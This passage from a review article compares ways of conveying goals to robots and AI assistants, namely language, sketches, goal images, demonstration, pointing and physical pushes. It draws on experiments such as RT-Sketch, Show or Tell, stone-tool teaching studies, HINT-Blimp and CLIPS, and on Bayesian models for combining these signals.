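The score is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers ranked recorded views of a simulated kitchen by this score, then counted how many of the top 25 showed the goal achieved. The table gives the averages for CLIP, a model trained on more than 400 million captioned images.

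| Goal given as | Recordings of one task (%) | Recordings of all tasks mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of the same kitchen | 90.8 | 77.3 |
| Photos from the internet | 60.7 | 37.0 |
| Drawings | 41.9 | 16.7 |
| Words | 9.8 | 0.0 |

Choosing at random from the recordings of one task would score 11.4 per cent, so the words did no better than chance. This reflects the matching method more than language, since robots of the time could already follow simple spoken commands. With recordings of one task, scores for drawings ranged from 0 to 98 per cent depending on the task.

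Cui and colleagues also note that the method doesn't suit goals defined by position. It could perhaps recognise an open microwave from a drawing, but not a row of mugs in the right order, even though drawings are most useful for showing how things should be arranged.

### RT-Sketch

A robot can follow drawings better if it is trained on them. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) started with about 80,000 recordings of people steering a robot through kitchen and office tasks. They needed a drawing of the result for each recording, too many to make by hand, so one person traced the final camera view of 500 recordings. The researchers used these tracings to train a network that turns photos into line drawings, and the network produced the rest. They then trained the robot on a mixture of plain line drawings, coloured ones, edge-detected images and untouched photos, so that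 it would learn to handle different amounts of detail.

The researchers compared RT-Sketch with RT-1, which took its goals in words, and RT-Goal-Image, which took them as photos. All three policies had learned from the same recordings. Sixty-two people watched videos of the robot and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it had reached the goal and put things in the right places. In ordinary scenes, the three policies got similar ratings on five of six skills. The researchers also measured how many pixels objects ended up from their intended positions and how often the robot readjusted things excessively.

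| Test | Position error: words | Position error: sketch | Position error: photo | Excessive retrying: words | Excessive retrying: sketch | Excessive retrying: photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 0% | 6% | 33% |
| Same, with 5 to 9 extra objects | – | 4.8 | 8.0 | – | 13% | 67% |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8.0 | 4.5 | – | 40% | 13% | – |

Sundaresan and colleagues summarise the advantage of sketches in the two harder tests as about twofold, but its size depended on the test. With extra objects on the counter, RT-Sketch's ratings were 1.5 to 1.6 times the photo policy's. With ambiguous instructions, they were 2.4 to 2.8 times the language policy's. Since ratings stop at 7, the language policy must have averaged less than 3, which means it was mostly failing.

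Some of those instructions were ambiguous only to RT-1. "Move apple near orange" is unclear to anyone when there are several oranges, but "move left apple near orange" would help a person, whereas RT-1 had never learned to use "left" in this way. A policy that handles language better might close part of the gap, although the newer policies that Jiang and colleagues tested often went to the wrong object even when the instruction was clear.

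The quality of the drawing mattered too. When the task was to move one object near another, the error was 3.5 pixels with sketches traced over the camera view and 7.2 pixels with freehand ones. Freehand drawings often get the perspective wrong, and the robot may treat that as part of the goal. Adding colour to a tracing hardly changed the error. Six other people each traced the same five goal photos, and the robot handled their 30 sketches about as well as the originals. However, tracing requires a view of the scene that shows where things should go, which a person may have to imagine.

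Drawings can also show a path. Sundaresan and colleagues contrast their method with earlier work in which the user draws a line over the image to show the robot how to move. With such a line, the user could direct the robot to carry a full mug around the laptop instead of over it, a choice that a picture of the result would not specify.

### Goal images in 2026

According to *GIFT* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), most large robot policies still don't use goal images systematically, because of the cost of training them to do so. Their method adds goal images to existing policies that take words and camera views. The user gives only an instruction. An image-editing model then takes about four seconds to turn the robot's first view into a picture of how the scene should look afterwards, and the policy receives this picture together with the instruction.

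To add the goal image without disrupting what the policy has already learned, the researchers subtract the features of the current view from those of the goal image and pass the difference through a layer whose weights start at zero. The goal image therefore has no effect at first, and its influence grows only as training makes it useful.

In one set of simulated tasks, adding goal images raised the average success of a policy called CogACT from 51.3 to 67.7 per cent. In another, where the background, lighting and surrounding objects varied, success rose from 61.3 to 74.7 per cent. The gains depended on the quality of the images. When stacking blocks, CogACT succeeded 15 per cent of the time without a goal image, 41 per cent with one from GIFT and 52.5 per cent with a photo of the true result. With images from an older editing model, it never succeeded. Goal images also didn't teach the robots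 new skills. OpenVLA, another policy, never put an apple in a drawer, with or without them.

When Fang and colleagues removed the instruction and kept the picture, success fell to 0 per cent on both tasks they tested, grasping and stacking. They conclude that language is still essential for this kind of adaptation. But the result doesn't show that a picture can't convey a goal, because CogACT had originally learned to act on words. It had only one further pass through the training data to learn to act on pictures alone, and that training was unstable. RT-Sketch and RT-Goal-Image worked without words because they had learned that way from the start.

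Unlike a user's sketch, GIFT's pictures add no information about what the person wants, because the editing model makes them from the instruction. If the user says "put the mug near the kettle" and the model draws the mug 40 cm away, the picture makes a vague request look exact. Showing her the picture before the robot moves would let her correct the distance.

### Copying what doesn't matter

The main weakness of detailed pictures is that they can lead a robot to keep adjusting things unnecessarily. In RT-Sketch's tests with extra objects around, the photo policy readjusted objects excessively in two-thirds of trials, often picking up and putting down the wrong one. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute this to the policy trying to match the photo too exactly. Each unnecessary grasp can undo the task by knocking something off the table. In the kitchen, a robot might get all eight mugs into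 the right order and then keep turning their handles to match the photo.

The simplest remedy is to leave out whatever doesn't matter, as a sketch does. This doesn't always work, and RT-Sketch sometimes kept nudging a bag of crisps that was already in place. A sender who has only photos can provide one from before and one from after, so that whatever stays the same largely cancels out. Cui and colleagues found that when the goals were images, comparing changes worked better than comparing the pictures themselves. Subtracting the current view also helped in GIFT, where success fell from 67.7 to 57.5 per cent without that step.

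She can also provide several photos that differ in everything she doesn't care about. Suppose six of the handles may point either way, and she sets them at random before each photo. After one photo, the robot can't rule out that all six directions matter. With two photos, an average of three handles will point the same way in both, and with four photos, an average of less than one will point the same way in all of them. Cui and colleagues found that using more goal images generally improved their results. But arranging the shelf four times is far more work than drawing it once and saying "ignore the handles".

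Robots can also treat an essential detail as incidental. When the task was to stand a can upright, both RT-Sketch and the photo policy tended to put it in roughly the right place but leave it on its side, even though the picture showed it upright. RT-1, which was given the instruction in words, stood the can up but left it further from the intended spot, with an error of 7.8 pixels compared with 5.1 for RT-Sketch and 4.2 for the photo policy.

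## Matching the channel to the content

Words and pictures can each fail to convey a different part of the same goal, as they did with the upright can. Researchers test which channel suits which content by giving several groups of senders the same thing to convey and restricting each group to one channel. Most of these comparisons are between language and demonstration.

### Counting examples and words

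Suppose the person wants the robot to sort a large box of mugs, keeping some of the eight types and discarding the rest. Each type can go either way, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Each new type she labels "keep" or "discard" halves the number of rules left, from 256 to 128, then to 64, and so on. The robot needs eight examples, one of each type, to be certain of the rule. If she picks mugs at random and all the types are equally common, she has to label about 22 on average, because many will be types she has already labeled.

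"Keep the whole ones" does the same job in four words. Picking out one mug from eight is a much smaller problem because it takes only three bits of information, enough to halve the options three times. One clear point can supply all three bits. Pointing is quick for choosing a mug but slow for teaching a rule, because she would have to point at each of the eight types and nod or shake her head each time.

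Not every rule can be stated briefly, however. With at most two feature words, joined by "and" or "or", she can express only 32 of the 256 rules, including "keep everything" and "keep nothing". If she chose her rule by tossing a coin for each type, she would usually need a longer sentence or a list. A sentence saves effort because people often want rules they have words for.

The robot can use the same fact to learn faster from examples. If it knows that the rule depends on a single feature, it has only six rules to consider. If she then keeps a small blue whole mug and a large white whole one, "keep the whole ones" is the only rule that fits both. How much better language works than examples therefore depends on which rules the receiver assumes are likely.

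### Teaching a rule to a partner

*Show or tell* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an online game much like the mug problem. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and each of the eight types was worth plus or minus one point. The learner saw the objects but not their values, while their partner, the teacher, saw both but couldn't collect anything.

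In each round, the learner had 30 seconds to study a screen with five objects in each corner, then 8 seconds to collect some of them. Afterwards, the teacher either typed messages to the learner or replayed the same screen while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to give the value of each of the eight types. In the first experiment, 416 people (208 pairs) finished all ten rounds.

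The rules came in three levels of complexity. If the objects were mugs, the simplest rule would be "keep the whole ones". An intermediate rule would be "keep whole blue mugs and chipped white ones", which depends on the combination of condition and color. One of the hardest would be "keep whole mugs if they are blue, and chipped mugs if they are large", which depends on condition, color and size.

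Learners in both groups did worse on harder rules, but performance fell more with demonstration than with language. The coefficients that Sumers and colleagues report imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language as with demonstration for the simplest rules, 2.3 times for the middle ones and 3.6 times for the hardest. At 3.6 times the odds, a learner who would be 60 per cent accurate with demonstration would be about 84 per cent accurate with language.

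Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a rule that was too simple, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. If the teacher collected mostly triangles, for example, the learner might decide that all triangles were good and nothing else was. Some teachers may also have simplified the rule themselves, because a rough version was enough to earn points.

A simple rule can be a fair substitute for one complicated rule and useless for another that sounds easier. Suppose the robot learns "keep the blue ones." If the person had the hardest rule above in mind, the robot will sort six of the eight types correctly. If she had the middle rule in mind, it will sort only four correctly, which is no better than tossing a coin.

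### When the sender can't name the features

Language might have done better because teachers could name the features that mattered. In a second experiment, with 284 pairs of people, Sumers and colleagues hid the objects' colours, shapes and fills from half of the teachers, but not from the learners. These teachers could still see where the objects were and which ones were good. The experiment used only the simple and middle rules.

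Typing teachers who couldn't see the features had to refer to individual objects, with phrases such as "first 3 positive". They wrote more than typing teachers who could see the features, but their learners did worse. On the middle rules, typing worked well only for teachers who could see the features. On the simple rules, every group usually conveyed the rule by the end, but learners whose teachers typed without seeing the features scored fewer points along the way than learners who watched demonstrations.

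Removing the features hardly affected demonstration. Teachers mostly just played well, and 75 per cent of their demonstrations earned the highest score possible on that screen. Their learners could work out for themselves what the chosen objects had in common.

On the middle rules, teachers who demonstrated rated the game easy, but their learners rated it hard. Partners who used language agreed about the difficulty. Demonstration had therefore moved much of the effort from the teacher to the learner, and the teacher didn't necessarily notice.

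When teachers played well, they also gave learners more evidence about what to collect than about what to leave. On the second screen, teachers overwhelmingly went to a corner where all five objects were good. Learners therefore never saw the teacher pass over a bad object there, and could only guess why the teacher had ignored the rest of the screen. In the mug box example, the person could show what to leave by taking out a chipped mug and visibly discarding it, but only if she thought to do so.

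*Show or Tell* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) reported a similar result from an earlier game with a different kind of rule. Objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles were always positive, triangles were worth nothing and squares were negative, while colour showed how large the value was. The table gives the average total score, out of a possible 186, for 164 pairs over ten rounds.

| How the teacher taught | Teacher saw shapes and colours | Teacher saw only the point values |
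|---|---|---|
| Typed messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone without a teacher also averaged 59 points, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours didn't improve scores on average. The other three groups did about equally well. None came close to the 168 points of people who played alone and could see the values directly.

In this game, language had no advantage in points even when teachers could see everything, but it did change what people learned. Learners who received messages from fully informed teachers were the only ones who gave enough weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. Learners who saw demonstrations were more likely to learn that circles in general were good. They probably still scored well with that rougher rule because every circle was worth something.

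The messages also had gaps, since even a precise sentence covers only what the sender thinks to include. Many teachers described the most valuable objects straight away but said only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

The same thing could happen in the kitchen. Suppose the person knows from experience which of her mugs leak, but has never noticed that they all have the same maker's mark underneath, so she can't tell the robot to discard the mugs with that mark. She can hand it the leaking mugs one by one, and it may find the mark itself if it examines the undersides. Listing the mugs' places on the shelf could also help, but only until someone moved them.

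These experiments have two main limits. First, communication went only one way, so learners couldn't ask what a message meant, and pairs couldn't agree on names for things they both needed to mention. Second, the content consisted only of rules about a few visible features. Sumers and colleagues expect the balance between language and demonstration to differ for physical skills. They note that teachers of music, dance, cooking and sport rely heavily on demonstration even though they have large specialised vocabularies.

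### Agents that start without a language

People in such experiments already share thousands of words. Yu, Goodman and Mu trained pairs of neural networks from scratch to teach each other, to test whether language keeps its advantage when teacher and learner start without a shared vocabulary (*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, 2023).

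Each colour and each shape had a value, and an object's value was the sum of the two. The teacher network had access to these values, while the student network had to choose the best of three objects without them. A language teacher could send ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80 that had no meaning at the start. A demonstration teacher could send two examples, each a set of three objects with the chosen one marked.

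The researchers made the task harder by increasing the number of colours and shapes from three each to six each, which raised the number of possible value assignments from 36 to 518,400. On assignments that the networks hadn't been trained on, demonstration worked better with three colours and three shapes, but language worked better with four or more of each. Language's success stayed nearly level from four to five and dropped slightly at six, while demonstration's kept falling.

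Yu and colleagues suggest that as a game adds colours and shapes, the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of useful generalisations, such as "red is good". There are 84 ways to choose three objects when the game has three colours and three shapes, but 7,140 when it has six of each. A teacher that can send only two examples has to choose from a larger and larger set. Demonstration did worse than language even when it allowed more distinct signals, so the number of signals alone doesn't explain the difference.

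The result for easy tasks is weaker evidence about people. On the easiest version, the language networks did about as well as the demonstration networks on the assignments used in training and fell behind only on new ones. Training covered about 29 of the 36 assignments, so the networks could do well on those by learning a message for each instead of learning what the symbols meant in general. People who already share a language don't have to invent one from 29 cases. In the 2023 experiments with people, language did at least as well as demonstration on the simplest rules.

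The researchers also trained the networks on different shares of the possible assignments, from 70 per cent down to 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, students who saw demonstrations did no better than chance, while those who received messages stayed well above it. In one such run, the language teacher used only two different messages for all the assignments. Two messages can't identify hundreds of separate cases, so each must have stood for something general about the values.

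This can be reconciled with the finding that language fails when the human teacher has less information, because the two kinds of teacher lacked different things. The network always knew the value of every colour and shape but had little practice at conveying it, while the human teachers could speak well but couldn't see the features they needed to talk about.

### Which to use first

Sumers, Ho and Griffiths suggested, based on their results, starting with demonstrations to convey the general behaviour and then correcting details in words. *Enhancing Agent Communication and Learning through Action and Language* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2023) tested the order in a simulation where a robot arm learned to stack three cubes in different arrangements. A demonstration added an example to the experience the robot learned from, while an instruction gave it a series of smaller goals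 to work through.

The researchers compared two kinds of pairs. In the first, the teacher took no special care to make its goals clear, and the learner took each signal literally. In the second, both had also learned to predict goals from behaviour, to help the teacher send clearer signals and the learner interpret them better. The scores combine how quickly and how well the robot learned, with higher scores being better.

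| Teaching | Ordinary teacher, literal learner | Goal-aware teacher and learner |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 28.8 | 35.7 |
| Instructions only | 28.3 | 30.6 |
| Demonstrations, then instructions | 34.3 | 36.2 |
| Instructions, then demonstrations | 31.2 | 34.2 |

Starting with demonstrations scored higher than starting with instructions in both columns, by 3.1 and 2.0 points. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also conclude that a mixture beats either channel alone, whatever the order, but their numbers don't fully support this. With the goal-aware pairs, demonstrations alone scored 35.7, higher than the 34.2 for instructions followed by demonstrations. The best mixture was only 0.5 points ahead of demonstrations alone, and the table gives no margins of error.

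In the simulation, the learner kept guessing until it had identified the right goal, and only then used the signal to practise. The scores therefore show which order helps a robot learn to stack cubes, not whether the goal got across. Someone who only wants to tell a skilled robot which stack to build can't conclude much from them.

### Teaching people to make stone tools

Stone-tool making is a better test for physical skills, because a sender has to convey how and where to strike. To make a simple cutting tool, people use a hammerstone to knock a sharp flake off a lump of flint, called a core. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) taught this to 184 adults to study how early humans might have passed on the skill.

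They compared five ways of learning, each adding something to the one before. Learners had five minutes with a tutor, then made as many good flakes as they could from a single core. Each then became the tutor for the next person, forming a chain. The table gives the researchers' estimates for the first learner in a chain, whose tutor was an experienced toolmaker.

| What the learner had | Total quality of flakes | Flakes that were usable | Usable flakes per 100 hits |
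|---|---|---|---|
| Only the tutor's finished flakes | 13.0 | 55% | 3 |
| A view of the tutor working | 15.7 | 58% | 4 |
| A tutor who could also slow down, turn for a better view and adjust the learner's grip | 15.4 | 72% | 6 |
| Gestures as well | 19.8 | 72% | 7 |
| Speech as well | 23.6 | 73% | 10 |

Watching a tutor work helped learners little more than seeing the finished flakes. The tutors in that group had no reason to make their movements clear, since their pay depended on their own flakes, not the learner's. When tutors could adapt the demonstration to the learner, the share of usable flakes rose from 58 to 72 per cent. So someone teaching a movement to a robot or a person should slow down and show it clearly, rather than expect them to learn it by watching her work.

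The best group could talk but also had everything else on the list, so the experiment shows what speech adds to demonstration and gesture but can't show how well speech works alone. The benefits also wore off quickly, and all the groups performed at similar levels by the fifth person in a chain. In the talking group, advice about the angle of the core soon became inaccurate, while advice about its edge lasted longer.

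*Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius, 2018) compared speech and gesture as ways of teaching stone tool-making. The 71 students received either five minutes of instruction, by gesture alone, speech alone or both, or no instruction. On a measure of average flake quality, the gesture group scored 3.0, the speech group 2.1, the group taught with both 3.8 and the uninstructed group 1.7. The speech group did significantly worse than the gesture group on this measure and three others, and was less satisfied with the teaching. It did not do significantly better than the uninstructed group.

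The two studies differ on what speech adds to gesture. Morgan and colleagues found strong evidence for a benefit across their six measures taken together, but Cataldo and colleagues point out that no single measure showed a significant difference. Cataldo and colleagues found no significant difference in their own study either, but only 11 students received both speech and gesture, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

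An experiment with a more specific task may explain part of the disagreement. In *Teaching to make stone tools*, Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017) taught 30 beginners to remove flakes in a fixed pattern, turning the core over after each flake and striking the scar left by the last one. Everyone worked on identical bricks, first beside an expert and then alone half an hour later. One group could only watch, another could also exchange gestures with the expert, and the third could watch, listen and ask questions.

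| Group | Flakes that followed the pattern, with the expert | Flakes that followed the pattern, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | 6% | 2% |
| Gestures | 59% | 5% |
| Speech | 80% | 53% |

The gesture group could follow the pattern while the expert was there but lost almost all of it afterwards, whereas the speech group kept most of what it had learned. The groups differed less in how well they struck. The amount of brick removed per blow averaged 14.0 for the speech group and 10.4 for the gesture group. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but with ten people in each group, only a large difference would have been.

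Words therefore seem to have helped people remember the rule about where to strike next more than they helped them strike well. The students in the study by Cataldo and colleagues only had to produce good flakes, with no set pattern to remember, which may be why adding speech made so little difference. If the person wants the robot to scrub mugs gently and change the water after every sixth one, she should demonstrate the scrubbing and tell the robot when to change the water.

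### Choosing a channel

Pointing is usually the easiest way to indicate a particular object in view. When several objects are similar, a sender who uses words alone has to find a description that fits only one of them. *DeicticVLA* (2026), a method for instructing robots with words, gestures or both, starts from this problem. A gesture can make such a description unnecessary, but this advantage shrinks when objects are farther away or more crowded together.

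Channels are harder to rank for conveying places. Pointing can show roughly where a mug should go, but rarely to the nearest centimetre. *MOMO* (2026) describes a system that lets people adjust a robot's movements by hand, in speech or on a screen. Its design is based on the view that physical guidance suits precise local corrections, a screen allows even finer adjustment, and language is better for requests such as "avoid the obstacle" but weaker for exact geometry. These are design judgements, not results from an experiment that isolates each channel.

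Yao and colleagues also recommend images for layouts, and video for patterns of movement. The RT-Sketch tests partly support the advice about layouts, since sketches clearly worked better than words only when the instructions were ambiguous.

The best recent evidence on conveying how something should move comes from animation. *Just Like This* (2026) tested a system that let people speak, point and demonstrate a motion to specify how a door, a bird and a flag should move. The 12 participants reported finishing 89 per cent of trials with it, compared with 47 per cent when they could only speak. The study was small, relied on participants' own judgement of whether they had finished, and can't separate the effects of pointing and demonstrating. But its results are consistent with the stone-tool finding that speech alone is a poor way to convey movement.

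Language suits exceptions and prohibitions because an example to demonstrate with may never come up. Suppose the person wants to keep every mug except the small white chipped ones. If she sorts eight mugs drawn at random from a large box with equal numbers of each type, she has a 34 per cent chance of never coming to one of those. The instruction "except the small white chipped ones" is six words long and can be given before any such mug appears. She could also look for one and discard it, but the robot would then have to work out which of the mug's features mattered.

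The other channels are even less suited to conveying facts about things out of sight. The person can point to the dishwasher to show where a mug is, but pointing can't easily convey that the mug has been there since Tuesday or that a guest will need it at six. A drawing would need a label to show that it states a fact. These examples suggest that language will work best, but they aren't a measured comparison.

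| Kind of content | Best channel | Evidence | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular object | Pointing if it is close and easy to see, with a word or two if similar things are nearby | Bangerter and Chevalley found that pairs who could see each other point needed fewer words | Good for people, weaker for robots, which still misread many gestures |
| Place | Pointing for a rough area, hand guidance or a mark on a screen for an exact spot | The designers of *MOMO* give this as a judgement, and experiments on pointing accuracy mostly used objects as targets | Weak |
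| Layout | A drawing or photo | Sundaresan and colleagues compared robots that followed words, sketches and photos | Moderate, because the tests mostly involved moving single objects |
| Manner of movement | Demonstration or gesture, with words for any rule about when or where | Cataldo and colleagues found speech alone no better than no instruction, and *Just Like This* also favours adding motion to speech | Moderate, from two small studies of different tasks |
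| General rule | Language, if both agents can perceive and name the features | Sumers and colleagues compared language with demonstration in 492 pairs, and Lombao and colleagues found that speech helped people retain a pattern | Strong for rules about a few visible features, limited for anything richer |
| Exception or prohibition | Language | Examples have to include the exceptional case, while a sentence can name it in advance | Weak, mostly from counting arguments |
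| Fact out of sight | Language, with pointing if only the location matters | The sender has nothing to demonstrate and often nothing to point at | Weak, from argument alone |

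## Using several channels in one message

Most requests contain several kinds of content, so people seldom rely on a single channel. In an example from *Just Like This*, a user building a 3D scene says "put a door on this gate, opening like this" while pointing at the gate and then sweeping a hand through an arc. The word "door" names the kind of object, pointing shows where it goes, and the sweep shows how it should open. Linguists use the term "manner deixis" for phrases such as "like this" that refer to the way something happens, much as "here" and "there" refer to places.

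Systems that accept such requests go back to Richard Bolt's "Put-That-There" (1980), which combined speech with pointing to specify both an action and what it applied to. *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (Gonzalez, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls it the seminal example because speech and pointing could each resolve ambiguity in the other.

The person in the kitchen might say "pour some milk into that one, like this", pointing at a mug and then slowly tipping an imaginary jug. The robot would have to guess the drink if she left out the word "milk", the mug if she didn't point, and the speed if she didn't mime the pouring.

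### Adding a movement to a sentence

The system in *Just Like This* fits a circle to the path of the user's palm. The centre of the circle suggests where the hinge goes, the angle covered suggests how far the door opens, and the speed of the hand gives the speed of the door. The system also compares the net angle with the total distance travelled. A hand that sweeps through 90 degrees and comes back has travelled 180 degrees but ended where it began, which suggests a door that swings open and shut. (If the hand retraces its path exactly, the two halves cancel out in the calculation and the system can't fit a circle.) A language model then interprets these numbers together with the words and the scene. Because the result is a set of adjustable values, the user can later say "slower" without repeating the gesture.

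The test of this system described earlier also had a condition in which people could speak and point but not demonstrate. In that condition, they reported finishing 69 per cent of trials, about halfway between the results for speech alone and for the full system. The biggest gain was on the door task, which three of the 12 participants finished with speech alone and all 12 finished with the full system. However, the finished scenes didn't match their targets significantly better on any of 14 measures, and participants found the full system more physically demanding (23 on a 100-point scale, against 3 for speech).

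Twelve people are enough to detect a large difference that nearly all of them share. Ten finished more tasks with the full system than with speech alone, and the other two finished the same number. The improvement from pointing to the full system is less certain, since four people finished more tasks and eight finished the same number. Even if demonstration made no difference, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all four changed in the same direction.

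### One formula for every signal

A robot that receives words, gestures and movements needs a common way to interpret them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal as a choice from a set of options. Each option stands for some behaviour by the robot, and the person is more likely to choose an option if she values that behaviour more:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

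Here $c$ is the signal she chose, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of signals she could have chosen, and $r$ is her reward function. The grounding function $\psi$ maps a signal to behaviour $\xi$, or to a range of behaviours if the signal allows more than one. As before, $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the best option.

To apply the formula to a new kind of signal, a designer has to specify the options and the behaviour each one stands for.

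| Signal | What she could have chosen | Behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Any movement | The movement itself |
| Instruction | Any sentence that suits the task | Everything that fits the sentence, with equal probability |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Any push | The planned movement, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |

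Pointing fits the same pattern if her options are the directions she could point in and each direction means "bring whatever lies along it."

Suppose the robot is fetching the large white chipped mug and the person switches it off. With the weights used earlier (+1 for blue, +1 for small and −2 for chipped), that mug is worth −2 to her, while stopping is worth 0. If $\beta$ is 1, she would press the switch 88 per cent of the time, whereas someone with no preferences would press it half the time. If the robot initially considered these two possibilities equally likely, her pressing the switch should raise its probability that she has those weights from 50 to 64 per cent.

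For language, the formula is equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts model. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot told not to go into the water. Standing still would obey the instruction, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. When the options are movements, the formula becomes inverse reinforcement learning.

The robot often has to guess which options a person had, and a wrong guess can make it misinterpret what she did. If it assumes she could have switched it off at any time, it will treat her not doing so as approval. That inference is wrong if the switch was out of her reach.

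### Multiplying the evidence

When several signals are independent given the reward function, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r)$$

Each signal can have its own options, grounding and $\beta$. Independence here means that if the robot already knew what the person wanted, observing one signal wouldn't help it predict the others. The signals are still related because they all depend on the same goal.

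Suppose all eight mugs are on the shelf, four small and four large. The person points from across the room, which leaves three candidates, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only the mug with probability 0.3 is small. She also says "small", which the robot expects to hear 90 per cent of the time if she wants a small mug and 5 per cent if she wants a large one (she may misspeak, or the robot may mishear her).

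| Mug | After the point | Chance of hearing "small" | Product | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| Small | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.89 |
| Large | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.03 |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.305. The robot is 89 per cent sure that the small mug is the one meant, although the point alone favoured one of its neighbours. The word alone would have given each of the four small mugs a probability of 24 per cent. The order of the signals does not affect the result.

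The choice of channel can also be evidence. If a person switches the robot off, she has chosen not to correct its arm or explain the problem, which suggests that stopping it mattered more. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and model it with the same kind of formula, in which the options are whole channels.

Suppose a woman in a kitchen points something out to a robot, and both a nearby mug and a distant one lie along the line of her pointing. Bangerter and Chevalley's experiments suggest that people point less when pointing is likely to fail. If the two mugs are equally likely at first, and she would point without speaking 80 per cent of the time for the near mug and 20 per cent for the far one, a silent point raises the probability that she means the near mug from 50 to 80 per cent. The robot should not draw this conclusion if she is silent because she is on the phone.

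### A push and then a word

*HINT-Blimp* (Koley, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of combination with a small robotic airship. A person can push it in roughly the right direction or tell it to go straight, left, right or back. The robot tries to infer both where the person wants it to go and the shape of the path. It keeps many candidate goals and paths, and gives more weight to those that fit each new signal.

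Five participants each did 60 trials, 20 with pushes alone, 20 with voice alone and 20 with both. In each trial, the participant had at most five signals to get the blimp to a target chosen at random from eight places. Participants succeeded in 86 per cent of trials with both channels, compared with 63 per cent with voice alone. One reason is that a single command, chosen from four, can't distinguish eight places, but it can identify the target once a push has narrowed the choice.

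Pushes carried more information. Nearly half of the successful push-only trials took a single push, but when the first push was ambiguous, the participant had to walk over to the blimp and push it again. When participants could use both channels, successful trials usually took two signals, and all five participants said they had settled on a push followed by a command.

In another test, an obstacle that only the person knew about blocked the direct route to the target. In one example, the person pushed the blimp towards the wrong goal and then said "go right". The robot inferred the correct goal and took a curved path around the obstacle. The push was useful despite its wrong direction because the robot treated it as partial evidence instead of a complete command.

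The results are good evidence that the method can work, but five people are too few to show how most people would use it. Even if only 55 per cent of people naturally pushed first and then spoke, there would be a 5 per cent chance that all five volunteers would do so. The 86 per cent figure is also less precise than one from 100 separate people, because one unusually skilled participant would affect 20 of the 100 trials.

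### Instructions alongside watched actions

People also reveal their goals by what they do while they talk. If a person puts three plates on the table and asks for "the forks and knives", the robot should bring three of each. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant built to make such inferences.

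CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both agents. She carries out her own part of the plan and mentions a few important steps from the rest, because describing all of it would take too long. For every possible goal, the assistant works out what such a plan would look like. It then asks how likely the person's actions and words would be under each plan, and uses a language model to score the words:

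$$P(\text{goal, plan} \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{goal, plan}) \prod_t P(\text{words}_t \mid \text{plan})\, P(\text{her action}_t \mid \text{plan})$$

The product runs over every step $t$ that the assistant has watched. The full formula also includes her decision whether to speak and how the world responds to each action. The assistant then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over the goals that remain possible, so it can help without being certain what she wants. In one problem, a player asked it to unlock a red door when there were two, and it chose the door that led to both gems she might have wanted.

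The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles in which a player needs keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 simulated household tasks. The table compares CLIPS with versions that used only the instruction or only the actions.

| Evidence used | Probability given to the true goal: puzzles | Probability given to the true goal: household | Length of the resulting plan: puzzles | Length of the resulting plan: household |
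|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 1.30 |

With the actions alone, the assistant did hardly better than guessing among the four gems, which would score 0.25, but the actions helped a good deal when it also had the instruction. In one puzzle, for example, "the red key" could mean any of three keys, and the player's movements show which of them would be useful to her. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two to reach her gem, and CLIPS fetches both.

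A hundred people guessed the goal in the same puzzles from the player's actions and instruction. Their guesses correlated closely with the program's (0.93), and they gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, gave it 0.29, but that is weak evidence about the models available now.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the problems to include ambiguous and incomplete instructions, so the table shows how much a second source of evidence can help when the first leaves doubt, but not how often the first leaves doubt in ordinary conversation. In their tests of how well the assistant helped, a simulated person followed the same sort of joint plan that CLIPS assumes, and real people may plan less cooperatively. The method also checks every possible goal and plan, which is manageable with four gems but not with everything a person might want in a kitchen.

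### How people combine channels without being taught

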